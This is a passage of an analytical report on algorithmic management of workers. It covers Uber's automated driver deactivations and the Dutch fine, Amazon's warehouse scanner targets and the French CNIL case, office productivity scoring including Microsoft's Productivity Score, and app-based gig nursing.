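In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over driver deactivations between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 French drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, states that no human took part in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, or in temporary or permanent deactivations for low ratings. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and has appealed. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that Uber has stopped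 the practices at issue. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, from the trade publication PPC Land, reports that the European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR to permit more decisions by software alone.

### The platforms' case

Uber presents flexibility as the main benefit of its system. Drivers choose when to log in, without applying for a shift or asking for time off, which helps people with children or another job. A company that had to pay drivers for waiting time would probably limit how many could log in at once. But some drivers in the Oxford workshop wanted more guidance on hours so that fewer of them would be waiting at the same time. Flexible hours are also less useful to drivers who cannot predict what they will earn in an hour.

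The efficiency argument is that software can match drivers with passengers better than a human dispatcher can, and can raise pay where drivers are scarce. The trips on which Uber lost money may be an example, since it paid drivers more than the fare to collect those passengers. One driver accepted that customers now get a car "just like that", but attributed it to the number of drivers "just sitting around". The data on waiting times support at least part of that complaint, since the drivers in the study did not spend less time idle, even if matching improved.

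The safety argument is strongest for quick suspensions, because waiting for a full investigation might leave a dangerous driver picking up passengers. Fraud checks also protect passengers from paying for needless detours. Uber told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that people reviewed any permanent closure, and that drivers could dispute decisions. It also said it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number supports its complaint that the fine was disproportionate, but it also weakens any case for automating those decisions, since having people review two or three cases a week across Europe would have cost very little.

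### What can be traced into later cases

Timed tasks, individual statistics and sales bonuses are older than the apps. Five other elements were new, at least in this combination, and are distinctive enough to look for elsewhere:

- Job offers that expire within seconds, with a record of every refusal.
- Customer ratings that can cost someone their work, as opposed to star ratings in general.
- Deactivation by software, with no human review or only a nominal one.
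- Pay that software sets separately for each task and can vary from person to person. Dubal traces this to consumer pricing, so a later employer could have taken the idea from retailers instead.
- A pool of people who are logged in and available but earn nothing until the software finds them a job, an arrangement that would be easy to recognise in a nursing app.

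## Amazon's warehouses: targets and idle time measured by scanner

Unlike Uber's drivers, Amazon's warehouse workers have an hourly wage and a manager in the building. Yet Amazon's software records their work in more detail than a ride-hailing app does, sometimes to the second. The warehouses therefore help to test whether close control by software depends on self-employed labour.

### From scans to a rate

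Every item, shelf, container and workstation in an Amazon warehouse has a barcode, and so does every worker's badge. A picker, who collects the items for customers' orders, scans the badge to log in, then scans a container, the item's location and the item. Amazon would need most of these scans just to keep track of its stock. But each scan also records the time and the worker, so the software can count how many items each person handles in an hour, which workers and managers call the "rate". The software records a long gap between scans as "time off task".

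*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) reports, based on online discussions among American Amazon workers, that a new picker had to collect over 200 items an hour, and 420 in peak season. That is at least one item every 18 seconds, or every nine seconds in peak season. Only receiving, stowing, picking and packing have target rates. Someone who trains colleagues or restocks the packing stations scans few items, so they or a manager must enter a code to explain the time.

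As an invented example, suppose a picker has a target of 200 items an hour and works at exactly that pace whenever possible. In four hours the picker takes a 15-minute break and loses 12 minutes to a stopped conveyor belt. The remaining 213 minutes are enough for 710 items. The rate then depends on which minutes count:

| Time left out of the calculation | Hours counted | Items per hour | Share of target |
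| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.00 | 178 | 89% |
| Stoppage | 3.80 | 187 | 93% |
| Stoppage and break | 3.55 | 200 | 100% |

One interviewee said that breaks counted against the rate, so workers had to go faster to make up the 15 minutes. The same worker said that reaching 99.6% of the target could still count as underperformance if the manager saw no excuse. That is a shortfall of about three items in 800.

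The stoppage would also appear as time off task. Interviewees said they had to explain gaps of more than three to five minutes, and that a manager who rejected the explanation could give a verbal warning and escalate the matter. One worker said that more than two hours of time off task meant "instant termination".

In France, supervisors saw gaps in scanning of more than ten minutes as a blue bar on a dashboard. Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a legal commentary, explains that Amazon sent an "awareness letter" to workers who had too much idle time or whose performance fell by more than 10% from one week to the next. Some workers later faced disciplinary sanctions.

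### What managers still decide

In the example, if the manager accepts the conveyor belt explanation, the picker's measured rate rises by nine items an hour, although the picker has worked no faster. Cheon and Erickson use the term "context prober" for a manager who checks whether a bad number has an innocent cause. This role fits Wood's category of conditional automation.

A warehouse manager can walk over and ask what happened, whereas Uber could not show that its fraud reviewers usually asked. But the interviewees did not consider this a dependable safeguard. Some said accurate records depended partly on getting on well with managers. The system once recorded one interviewee as on a break for an hour while she was working, and she thought she had avoided trouble only because the managers knew her. Others said managers used the data to harass people.

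Managers are also judged on measures such as the volume of goods handled per hour worked. An interviewee said that some managers edited activity records to "hide hours" and improve this figure. Amazon's internal documents mention the same practice, according to a Business Insider investigation that the Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised in *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026). The documents concern software that recommends where to put warehouse staff. Managers ignored its recommendations and asked engineers to turn the automation off. Fadilpasic (2026), in *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, adds that managers feared the software would leave their areas with too few people and thought it could not recognise urgent work.

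In one planning document, the ultimate goal for 2026 was to enforce the software's decisions. Amazon told Business Insider that the story's premise was incorrect. The company said it was testing the software at a few American warehouses and that managers still made the final staffing decisions.

Amazon argues in its documents that it cannot measure an algorithm's accuracy while managers keep overriding it. That is true, but some overrides may correct real mistakes, and enforcing the algorithm's decisions would prevent those corrections. It would also put managers under the kind of direction that pickers already have. Project Eluna is a less intrusive tool. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), published on Amazon's own news site, presents it as an AI agent that helps warehouse operators make better-informed decisions.

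### How workers respond

Cheon began reading two Reddit forums and a Discord channel for Amazon warehouse workers in September 2020, and observed them more intensively for two months in 2021 and two in 2022. She also interviewed 16 non-managerial workers from 16 warehouses in 12 American states, for 81 minutes on average. Many others turned her down, mostly because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or were too tired. People who use such forums may know more ways around the system than their colleagues, so the study is better evidence of which tricks exist than of how common they are.

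Some of the tricks raise the measured rate. A picker assigned a route with items far apart can log out for five minutes while the software gives the route to someone else, then log back in for a better one. In "virtual picking", workers print the barcodes for shelves and items and scan them in one place instead of walking to each shelf. A stower with ten copies of a book can scan the book and the shelf ten times in a row, then put all ten away together.

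Workers use other tricks to rest. Some pickers open a menu screen before going to the toilet, because time on that screen does not count as a gap between scans. One stower described asking a friend at the next station to scan an item for them while they were away.

Cheon and Erickson interpret these tricks using an idea from the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who once worked in a factory that paid by the piece. The workers there turned beating their quota into a game, which made a dull job bearable but also got more work out of them. Cheon and Erickson argue that most of the Amazon tricks similarly keep productivity high, so the company has little reason to stop them.

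This is convincing in the case of a picker who collects small items first to build up a good rate before fetching a popcorn machine. It is less convincing in the case of someone who logs out of a bad route, because a colleague then has to take it. The ten-book trick could also cause errors in the stock records if the worker miscounts. Burawoy's colleagues earned a bonus for beating the quota, whereas the interviewees talked mostly about staying out of trouble.

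Amazon also runs contests in which fast workers win "swag bucks" to spend on Amazon goods, according to an opinion article, *Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell’s “1984” Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans* (Rosenblum, 2026).

The study found little collective resistance. Workers shared tips online but mostly used them alone, and they rarely exchanged advice in person, partly because they worked fast at separate stations.

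### The French fine and the appeal

The French data protection authority, CNIL, inspected two Amazon warehouses in November 2019, following press reports about working practices there. The two sites had 2,714 employees and more than 3,000 temporary workers. On 27 December 2023 CNIL fined Amazon France Logistique, which runs the group's large French warehouses, €32 million. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) lists three indicators that it considered illegal:

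- "Stow Machine Gun" signalled an error if a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one while putting stock away.
- "Idle time" signalled that a scanner had been inactive for ten minutes or more.
- "Latency under ten minutes" signalled interruptions of between one and ten minutes.

Stow Machine Gun looked for people who worked too fast. It would presumably catch anyone in France who tried the ten-book trick.

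CNIL did not object to the scanners or to Amazon following the work in real time. It considered Stow Machine Gun too intrusive because Amazon could monitor storage work constantly, to the nearest second, and record an error when someone worked too quickly. It objected to the other two indicators because workers might have to justify even very short interruptions. It also objected to Amazon keeping all the detailed data on each worker for 31 days, because it thought live data and weekly summaries were enough for supervisors to reassign, train and assess people. The fine also covered lesser breaches, including poorly secured video surveillance, which Amazon did not contest.

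Amazon argued that anyone who stowed an item in under 1.25 seconds had probably created a safety risk or a stock error. It said idle time could indicate a technical fault, a worker who needed help or an excessive break. Supervisors could not personally check whether thousands of people were at their stations. During the proceedings, Amazon nevertheless promised to stop using the Stow Machine Gun data, raise the threshold for idle time to 30 minutes and keep data for only seven days. When it appealed, it called CNIL's conclusions "factually incorrect", according to Reuters' *Amazon appeals $34.6 million fine by French regulator over staff monitoring*.

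On 23 December 2025 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million. PPC Land reports that the court found all three indicators lawful. It held that Stow Machine Gun did not force anyone to work at a particular speed, and that the idle-time indicator ignored pauses under ten minutes. The latency indicator covered only the periods just before and after scheduled breaks. But the court agreed with CNIL that Amazon had not justified keeping every indicator for 31 days, and called this "serious negligence".

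A French supervisor may therefore still see that someone stopped scanning for 11 minutes and ask why. The ruling limits how long Amazon can keep the details, which makes it harder to build a case against a worker from a month of small pauses. It does not limit how fast Amazon may require people to work because, unlike California's warehouse quota law, the GDPR regulates personal data and not the pace of work.

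### Pace and injuries

Fast, repetitive lifting and reaching can plausibly injure people, but the effect of scanner targets is hard to separate from that of warehouse work in general. A report by the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house of parliament, describes how the pace of work has increased over the years and notes a high accident rate in logistics. It finds slightly fewer accidents in large warehouses, which are presumably the most likely to use detailed tracking. It also finds that official figures miss some accidents, so the difference could be partly due to how sites report them.

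*Algorithmic Management practices in regular workplaces* (Rani, Pesole and González Vázquez, 2024) reports mixed effects of algorithmic management in case studies for the European Commission and the International Labour Organization. Workers at one Italian logistics company said that new technology had reduced physical strain and made their work safer. In South Africa the researchers found that work had intensified, and they saw a risk of the same in Italy, France and India. But supervisors were present at interviews in Italy and France, and the researchers call the findings on job quality in those two countries inconclusive.

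Amazon says its newer warehouse technology is meant to reduce repetitive tasks and improve safety while raising productivity, but these aims can conflict. A robot that brings shelves to a picker saves walking, but the picker may then repeat the same movement more times an hour. In its defence of Stow Machine Gun, Amazon itself treats excessive speed as a safety risk, but only at speeds far above the usual targets.

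Better evidence would come from comparing injuries at similar warehouses with different targets, or at the same warehouse before and after its targets changed. The injury counts would also have to be reliable, and the French report suggests they may not be.

### What resembled the platforms

Almost none of the five features that distinguish Uber's system apply to warehouse workers. They receive tasks instead of offers they can refuse, and customers do not rate them. Their wage does not change from item to item, and they are still paid while they wait for work. Managers can hear their side before disciplining them.

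Amazon's scanner targets are more likely to have developed separately, or from Taylor's use of the stopwatch, than to have been borrowed from ride-hailing apps such as Uber. Barcodes were in everyday use decades before those apps, and tracking stock by scanner also records each worker's speed, much as routing calls produced call-centre statistics. This does not establish when an employer first used scanners to set individual targets.

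The warehouses depended heavily on people with less job security. In 2019 Amazon used 21,000 temporary workers in its French warehouses, compared with 6,200 employees. CNIL found that until April 2020 the company did not make sure temporary workers received its privacy policy before collecting their scanner data. But both groups used the same scanners, and nothing in the decision suggests that Amazon tried the system on temporary workers first.

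Amazon's delivery work is much closer to the platform model. In 2015 the company started Amazon Flex, a programme in which self-employed people use an app to find shifts and deliver parcels in their own cars. Van drivers who work for Amazon's contractors also use an app called Amazon Flex. According to Rosenblum, they receive a phone at the start of a shift and log in by facial recognition. The app then shows them which parcels to deliver, where and in what order.

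Like Uber, Amazon uses software to direct drivers it does not employ, but another company employs and pays these drivers. They use the same app as Amazon's self-employed drivers, which suggests that Amazon used similar methods for both groups. This does not prove that the methods began with the self-employed, since parcel companies such as UPS already recorded their drivers' work in great detail.

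The cameras in the vans probably derive more from haulage than from ride-hailing. Netradyne, which makes them, sells camera systems for vehicle fleets, and Levy found cameras that watched drivers' eyelids among the fleet management products available to lorry firms. Whatever the technology's original source, it is fairly clear that it spread from a large company to its suppliers, because Amazon brought the app and the cameras to contractors that might not have chosen either.

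### Whether other companies copied Amazon

Cheon and Erickson write that many e-commerce and logistics companies take pride in "Amazonifying" their operations, so Amazon's methods of control may have spread through imitation. The study does not trace a particular target or disciplinary rule from Amazon to another employer, however, and a company can use the word to mean faster delivery or better stock control without adopting Amazon's rules on idle time.

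Case studies by Rani and colleagues show related technology in use well beyond Amazon. Their logistics cases cover handheld scanners, robots that pick and store items, software that plans postal workers' routes, and forecasts of staffing needs. The main reasons for adopting these tools in all four countries studied were efficiency and better service. A company with those aims might imitate Amazon, but it might also buy a scanner system because a vendor offered one. The researchers describe algorithmic management as expanding from labour platforms to regular workplaces, but these motives would explain its adoption without any influence from platforms.

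The studies are more informative about what happens after a company adopts the technology. Employers in India and South Africa were already using it to monitor workers, and some South African workers were punished as a result. In Italy and France, legal safeguards seemed to be preventing a major impact, though this is less certain because supervisors were present at the interviews. So companies can adopt similar tools without disciplining workers to the same degree. In all four countries, trade unions generally had little involvement in decisions about the technology.

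Competition may also spread high targets without direct copying. When CNIL set the fine, it took into account that the monitoring gave Amazon an advantage over other online retailers. A rival that promises equally fast delivery has a reason to demand a similar pace from its staff, even if it knows little about how Amazon measures work. That would not be migration in the strict sense, because the rival would not have adopted Amazon's system.

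## Offices: activity tracking and productivity scores

Office monitoring software treats a long gap in computer use as a sign that someone has stopped working, much as Amazon treats a long gap between scans. That inference is weaker in an office, where people can spend an hour reading, thinking or talking to a colleague without touching the keyboard.

### What the software records

Monitoring software can log keystrokes, mouse movements, search queries, websites visited and the use of messaging apps. According to *Three ways 'bossware' surveillance technology is turning back the management clock* (2022), some products also let managers view an employee's screen and record webcam video. Ordinary office programs record activity too. Privacy International's *WFH* explains that an administrator of Microsoft Teams, a program for chat and video calls, can look up how long a particular person spent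 on calls and how many messages they exchanged.

Door badges show when people enter and leave a building, and GPS trackers can follow them elsewhere. Some employers want this information to check that staff have stopped working from home. *AI Is Turbocharging Bosses’ Efforts to Spy on Their Workers* (Arria, 2026) reports that the US Department of Agriculture hired the software company Palantir to build a tool that tracks department employees' return to the office.

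A typical dashboard reduces the records to active hours and idle time, gives each employee a productivity score and ranks them against their colleagues. These figures depend heavily on the employer's settings. At one French property company, the software counted people as inactive after 3 to 15 minutes without keyboard or mouse use, according to Lewis Silkin's *Property watch real estate company fined for excessive surveillance* (2025). The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the company also labelled certain websites productive or unproductive. The software timed visits to each kind and regularly took screenshots.

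Arthur Cox's *Employee monitoring at work* reports that a company used activity-tracking software to measure some employees' work from home from September 2021 to October 2022. After complaints, CNIL, France's data protection authority, fined the company €40,000 in December 2024. The fine also covered two cameras that continuously recorded video and sound in work and rest areas.

### A useful day with a low score

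As an invented example, suppose an employer divides the minutes an employee spends typing or clicking in "productive" programs by the 450 minutes of the working day. An analyst's day might look like this:

| Activity | Minutes spent | Minutes counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing a report and answering emails | 210 | 210 |
| Working out a calculation on paper | 90 | 0 |
| Helping a new colleague in person | 90 | 0 |
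| Watching a training video on an "unproductive" site | 60 | 0 |
| Total | 450 | 210 |

The analyst scores 47%, while a colleague who spends 360 minutes sorting old emails into folders scores 80%. If the analyst asks a manager to count the calculation and the manager agrees, the analyst's score rises to 67%.

Carol Kraemer, who managed more than a dozen people, had a similar problem, according to a New York Times article by Jodi Kantor and Arya Sundaram (reposted by Low, 2022). Her employer's software did not register thinking, reading printouts or doing maths on paper, so she needed approval to count this work as "manual time". Mentoring her staff did not always leave a digital trace either. *The rise of the worker productivity score*, ELinfonet's copy of the same article, adds that Kraemer sometimes did "busywork" to build up clicks.

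The same article describes a hospice in Minneapolis that required its chaplains to earn "productivity points". A visit to a dying patient could earn as little as one point, and taking part in a funeral earned one and three-quarters. A chaplain who stayed all afternoon with one frightened patient could presumably earn fewer points than a colleague who made several short visits. Ryan Fuller, a former Microsoft vice president for workplace intelligence, told the reporters that "we don't know what we should be measuring".

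Research at the University of Queensland suggests that scores also change what people do. Among 283 British employees in 23 industries, those whose organisations measured behaviour more intensively were more likely to neglect untracked work, according to Inside State Government's *Employee performance monitoring proves a pitfall for HR, study finds*. This went with lower engagement and a stronger intention to quit a month later, particularly among people who thought their organisation's processes were unfair. These are correlations, so they do not prove that measurement caused the neglect.

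### Working from home after 2020

About half of the American companies in a 2007 survey already monitored their staff electronically. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) still cited that survey as the latest representative one. Lockdowns gave employers a new reason to monitor staff, because managers could no longer see who was at their desk. *Microsoft Developing Workplace Surveillance System to ‘Score’ Meeting Productivity* (2020), by the American privacy group EPIC, reported a rapid increase in monitoring by December 2020. *It’s Always a Losing Game* (Sum, Shi and Fox, 2024), a study of how workers understand and resist surveillance, also links its growth to remote work.

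By 2022, eight of the ten largest private employers in the United States tracked individual workers' productivity, according to Kantor and Sundaram. That count covers all kinds of jobs, but they found that the practice was spreading to jobs that require graduate degrees. Excerpts from their article in The Living Library describe scoreboards that showed some radiologists their "inactivity" time. The bank J.P. Morgan routinely tracked how employees spent their days, including their phone calls and emails. At UnitedHealth Group, an American health insurer, low keyboard activity could reduce pay and bonuses.

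### Microsoft's Productivity Score

Microsoft previewed a tool called Productivity Score in May 2020 and released it that October, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft Criticised For ‘Workplace Surveillance’ Feature*. It was part of Microsoft 365, the subscription package that includes Word, Outlook and Teams. In a launch post, Microsoft (2020) described it as a way for organisations to see how well they were using this software during the pandemic, and said it was "not a work monitoring tool".

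Microsoft's productivity score ran from 0 to 800, with up to 100 points in each of eight categories. Five covered people's habits in communication, meetings, content collaboration, teamwork and mobility, and three covered technology, such as network connectivity. For teamwork, Microsoft calculated the percentage of people who worked together in shared workspaces such as Teams. The score measured the use of Microsoft's products, which may have little to do with productivity. An office that settled everything in conversation would score badly on teamwork, however much it got done.

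Critics objected mainly to the personal data behind the score. During the preview, Microsoft had added a feature that showed users' names alongside their actions over 28 days. Behr reported in *Microsoft Office 365 Tracking Features Attacked as Surveillance* that managers could search monthly reports on each employee, based on 73 metrics, including the number of emails sent. An organisation could hide the names, but the privacy researcher Wolfie Christl pointed out that Microsoft displayed them by default. He called Microsoft 365 a "full-fledged workplace surveillance tool" in a post on 24 November 2020, quoted in Information Age's *How would you rate your productivity at work out of 10?*.

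The New Republic wrote that the single number could represent an employee's effectiveness as well as an organisation's. Microsoft said it had never designed the product to score individuals. This correction is important, but it would not have reassured an employee whose manager could read the 73 metrics.

On 1 December, a week after Christl's post, Microsoft (2020) announced that it was removing users' names altogether. The five categories about people's habits would show only totals for the whole organisation. The three technical categories would still identify devices, so that IT staff could fix faults.

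The reversal was quick, but it covered only one product. The Teams administration page that Privacy International describes is a separate source of data on individuals. The group also warns that in a small organisation, managers may be able to work out from the totals who did what. On the day of the reversal, EPIC reported that Microsoft had applied for a patent on a system to score meetings using participants' body language and facial expressions. Companies patent many things they never sell, so the application is weak evidence of Microsoft's plans.

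### What office staff could do that drivers could not

Microsoft had more to lose from bad publicity than Uber did. Uber built its management software for its own use, so drivers who disliked it had to persuade Uber. Microsoft had to sell its software to other organisations, many of which had privacy officers, staff representatives and reputations to protect. The managers who would read the reports probably used Microsoft 365 themselves, so they would have appeared in the data too.

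Some employees also have a say before monitoring begins. *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*, by Siegel, König and Jörg, explains that German employers must involve the works council when they introduce a monitoring system, and that the council can block certain changes. Uber's drivers had no comparable say when the company changed their pay system.

Complaints have also worked against individual employers. According to The Living Library, Barclays sent British staff messages such as "Not enough time in the Zone yesterday" but stopped after an uproar. Office staff had no special advantage under data protection law, since Uber drivers in France also complained to the regulator. Kraemer's busywork suggests that even a manager may find it easier to satisfy the software than to get rid of it.

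The Microsoft case supports Doctorow's point that powerful people get results when they complain. It fits the rest of his "adoption curve" less well, because Microsoft offered the product to ordinary offices from the start, without first working out its faults on people with less power.

### Twenty-five workers in California

In October 2026 the UC Berkeley Labor Center and a coalition of research and labour organisations published *Bossware Comes to California*. According to Lansing (2026), in *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?*, the report's evidence is the first-hand experience of 25 workers in industries including healthcare, warehousing, software engineering, cleaning, sanitation and hospitality. The report also names dozens of products that collect and analyse data about individual workers.

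The report's main finding is that bossware is widespread across industries, especially the kind that collects biometric data such as fingerprints, facial features or voice characteristics. Some systems also collect data outside working hours. Víctor Sánchez, who heads one of the organisations in the coalition, was most alarmed by the secret tracking of workers' emotions. Sánchez also said that some workers in the report lost their jobs and could not find out whom to appeal to.

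Twenty-five workers' accounts are enough to establish that a practice exists, but not how common it is. The variety of industries makes it unlikely that bossware is confined to one of them. If the workers were spread evenly over the six industries Lansing lists, there would be about four in each. If an employer practice affected 10% of workers in an industry, four workers picked at random would all be unaffected about two times in three. The sample is also too small to show whether hospitals monitor people more closely than hotels do.

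People who agree to talk to a labour coalition may also have had worse experiences than their colleagues. The interviews are even weaker evidence of what employers intend, because workers can describe what the software did to them but usually cannot know why the company bought it. Sánchez believes that employers want to deskill jobs and move towards a "workerless future", and that the data they collect helps them do it.

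### Why employers monitor

According to Siegel and colleagues, employers usually monitor workers to maintain productivity, protect company secrets and other interests, and avoid legal liability. Some also want to keep staff safe or help them improve. A firm that handles confidential files has a good reason to record who opened them, and a location device can help rescuers find an employee after an accident. Monitoring can also benefit workers, for example when a time clock proves that they worked overtime.

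The productivity argument for monitoring rests on what economists call the agency problem. An employer pays for work but cannot see all of it, so an employee can do less than agreed without losing any pay. Monitoring should make this harder. But employees may also take it as a sign of distrust and put in less effort.

These reasons justify collecting different amounts of data. To investigate a leaked document, an employer needs to know who opened the file, but not how many minutes each person spent typing. The French property company said its cameras were meant to prevent property damage, but that hardly explains why they also recorded sound in the rest area.

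### Whether monitoring improves performance

Psychologists have combined the many small studies of this question in meta-analyses, which average the results and give more weight to larger samples. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, a 2020 draft by Ravid, White and colleagues, used 73 samples with 17,512 people. Siegel, König and Lazar used 70 samples. Both express the results as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and a range that includes zero is compatible with no effect.

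| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance | .05 (−.01 to .12) | −.01 (−.06 to .03) |
| Stress | .19 (.15 to .23) | .11 (.05 to .17) |
| Job satisfaction | −.02 (−.12 to .08) | −.10 (−.16 to −.04) |

Neither analysis found a reliable overall gain in performance, and both found more stress. The effect on stress is small on average, and even by the higher figure, monitoring accounts for less than 4% of the differences in stress between people. Ravid and colleagues did find a modest gain (.11) in performance of core job tasks. Siegel and colleagues found slightly more counterproductive behaviour, such as working less than agreed, which monitoring is supposed to prevent.

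The effects probably vary widely between workplaces. In the draft by Ravid and colleagues, performance was somewhat better where monitoring served safety or administration (.16) and no better where employers gave no reason for it (−.07). However, the ranges for these two figures overlap, and Siegel and colleagues found no clear difference by purpose. They found that stress rose more when the system gave people feedback (.27) than when it did not (−.02). If that holds in offices, a dashboard that shows employees their own scores may cause more stress than one that only managers see.

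Much of this research is also far removed from a modern office. In one experiment, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Siegel and colleagues found no link between monitoring and stress in laboratory studies but a correlation of .16 in workplaces, so the experiments may understate the harm. But most of the workplace studies did not assign monitoring at random, and stressful workplaces may simply monitor more. Many took place in call centres, and half of all the studies date from 2009 or earlier.

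Newer research has not settled how monitoring affects workers. Liu, Zhou and Nian propose that two opposite reactions explain why it has no average effect on performance. In an online experiment, a workplace survey and a ten-day diary study, monitored people felt that their employer treated them as objects. Some became hostile and worked worse, while others tried to deal with the problem and worked better. Siegel, König and Jörg surveyed blue-collar workers in 29 German organisations and again linked monitoring to stress. They expected an influential works council or a helpful purpose for the monitoring to soften the effect, but found no evidence that either did. *The power of precision* (2024) instead links algorithmic monitoring to better well-being, especially when employers explain how the system works.

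An employer who buys activity tracking to raise output is relying on weak evidence. The case for tracking for security and compliance is stronger, because it does not depend on people working harder.

### Monitoring built into office software

In offices, monitoring has spread mostly through general software that employers already own. Productivity Score used data that Microsoft 365 collected anyway as people sent emails and joined meetings. A company that already paid for the package could start monitoring without copying Uber, or even thinking of itself as a company that monitors people. Siegel, König and Jörg write more generally that monitoring today may be a built-in function of a product rather than a deliberate decision by managers. Lorry firms acquired extra tracking features in a similar way, except that a law had required them to buy the device.

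Doctorow tells a different story in Pluralistic's *Podcasting "Gig Work Is the Opposite of Steampunk"* (2023). In his account, the early targets included home-based call-centre workers at a company called Arise, mostly Black women whom the company treats as small businesses, followed by Amazon's warehouse staff and drivers. Bossware then spread rapidly among people working from home during the lockdowns. This sequence is plausible for surveillance in the home, but Doctorow does not identify a vendor or contract that connects Arise to office software, and American employers were already monitoring clerks by the 1980s.

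Christl wrote that detailed metrics on employees had mostly been "the domain of fringe software vendors" until Microsoft built them into its main product. This criticism suggests that the practice could become mainstream without passing through the platforms, since both kinds of vendor sold to employers. It did not depend on the pandemic either, since Siegel and colleagues cite a 2019 Microsoft source on software that analyses how much time employees spend in meetings.

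Built-in monitoring can also be hard for employers to notice. KQED's *California’s New AI ‘Bossware’ Laws Are About to Take Effect* (2026) reports that it is unclear how many employers realise that software they already use may break the state's new laws on AI at work.

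## Nursing and home care: app control in a regulated profession

Some of the largest hospital systems in the United States have used "gig" nurses since 2016, booking them through an app for a single shift. This market should be much harder for a platform to enter than taxi rides, because nurses and nursing assistants need a licence or certificate and inspectors check their workplaces. The apps arrived after Uber and openly resemble it, so they are the closest test so far of whether platform methods moved into regulated work.

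*Uber for Nursing* (Wells and Spilda, 2024), a study for the American think tank the Roosevelt Institute, examined four of these companies. ShiftKey, CareRev and Clipboard Health treat their workers as self-employed, while ShiftMed employs its workers.

### Bidding for a shift

A new worker uploads a licence, vaccination records and the results of drug and tuberculosis tests. There is no interview. The app then lists open shifts, usually of 6, 8 or 12 hours. Some pay a fixed rate, but for others workers compete by naming the lowest hourly pay they would accept.

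Clipboard Health's "Quick Bid" auctions last five minutes, according to AI Now Institute's *Uber for Nursing* (2026), a sequel to the Roosevelt study. Bids are private, the lowest one wins, and the winner cannot cancel. ShiftKey suggests how much to bid. AI Now Institute's *Primer on Gig Nursing* (2026) describes a nursing assistant in Georgia whose suggested bid was sometimes $23.25 and sometimes $25.58. If she bid too many times, she had to take the facility's default rate.

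Nurses who bid for work tell the company how little they would accept, whereas Uber, which does not ask drivers to underbid each other, has to infer this from the offers they refuse. Nobody outside the nursing companies knows whether they use past bids to set later offers, but those bids would be better data for setting pay individually than anything Uber collects.

CareRev's "Smart Rates" is closer to Uber's dynamic pricing. It recommends hourly rates to hospitals based on demand and past performance. One hospital administrator told researchers that dynamic pricing saved money because the hospital would otherwise probably have raised pay for everyone who picked up a shift.

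Wells and Spilda report that two nurses can get different pay for the same hours in the same hospital. They suggest that the apps may set pay based partly on what a nurse accepted before, how often she bids or how much debt she has. They give no evidence that any of the four companies uses debt, and bidding would produce unequal pay even if the software treated every nurse alike.

ShiftKey also charges workers for each shift. In 2026 it charged $7.97 for background checks and insurance, up from $6 in 2024. Workers who want their earnings sent to a debit card pay another 2% or $2.99, whichever is more. A worker who earns $186 for an eight-hour shift at $23.25 an hour and chooses the debit card pays $11.69 in total, or about 6%.

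### Scores, cancellations and exclusion

On the nursing apps, hospitals and nursing homes rate workers for attendance, punctuality and performance, as Uber's passengers rate drivers. The companies also calculate their own scores. ShiftMed's reliability score depends on how many shifts a worker completes and how much notice they give when they cancel, and staying late can lower it. A high score gives earlier access to shifts, much like Deliveroo's ranking of couriers. A low score can lead to temporary or permanent suspension.

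Clipboard Health's attendance points work like Uber's cancellation rate, but they can put patients at risk. An Uber driver who accepts a bad trip to protect a score mostly harms their own income. A nursing assistant in Oregon, called Kristin in the study, tested positive for Covid-19 and could not work out how to cancel her shift without losing points. She asked the facility to cancel instead, and it refused, so she went to work, where she could have infected her patients.

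On another shift Kristin developed a hernia while moving a patient. Clipboard Health said she had walked out. It paid her nothing for that shift and deactivated her account for two weeks. ShiftKey's contract lets the company drop a worker for any reason. European drivers could challenge Uber's deactivations under data protection law, but American nurses have no equivalent federal right. Clipboard Health's and CareRev's contracts also require them to settle disputes by private arbitration and rule out class actions.

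Hospitals can cancel much more freely. If a hospital cancels a CareRev nurse's shift more than two hours before it starts, she gets nothing. If it cancels later, she sometimes gets two to four hours' pay. Dana, a nurse in St Louis, arranged childcare and woke at 5 a.m. to find out whether she still had work. Like Uber drivers waiting between trips, these nurses can go unpaid for time they have kept free for work.

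The apps also track workers' phones on the way to a shift and use them to clock workers in and out. Some workers lost pay because a weak signal kept them from clocking in.

Nurses can face this kind of control even as employees. ShiftMed employs its workers, pays into social insurance and gives them some basic employment rights, but it still scores and suspends them. One of its nursing assistants had just finished 16 hours at a care home when a supervisor told her to stay for four more. ShiftMed told her the home could require this.

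### What 29 workers reported

Wells and Spilda interviewed 15 nurses and 14 nursing assistants for about an hour each between November 2023 and September 2024. They recruited the workers through LinkedIn and other participants, and paid them a small sum. They also read contracts, company documents and online forums. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the 29 workers are typical, because nobody has a reliable estimate of how many people do this work.

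Thirteen of the 29 said they had taken excessive risks with their own health or safety. Most facilities gave them no orientation, so they often did not know where to find supplies or how to open patients' records. Some said regular staff resented their pay and gave them the hardest patients. The study did not compare them with agency nurses, who may arrive knowing just as little about a hospital.

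App work paid more than ordinary jobs, at least before costs. The nursing assistants averaged $22 an hour, compared with $18.33 for employed assistants nationally, and the nurses averaged $59, compared with $45.42. But 14 of the 29 workers said they could not live on app work alone. One assistant, called Ashley, earned about $23 an hour, or roughly $13 after costs, according to the study. On an eight-hour shift, ShiftKey's fees explain only about $1 an hour of that drop. The rest presumably comes from taxes, expenses and unpaid time, but the study does not itemise them.

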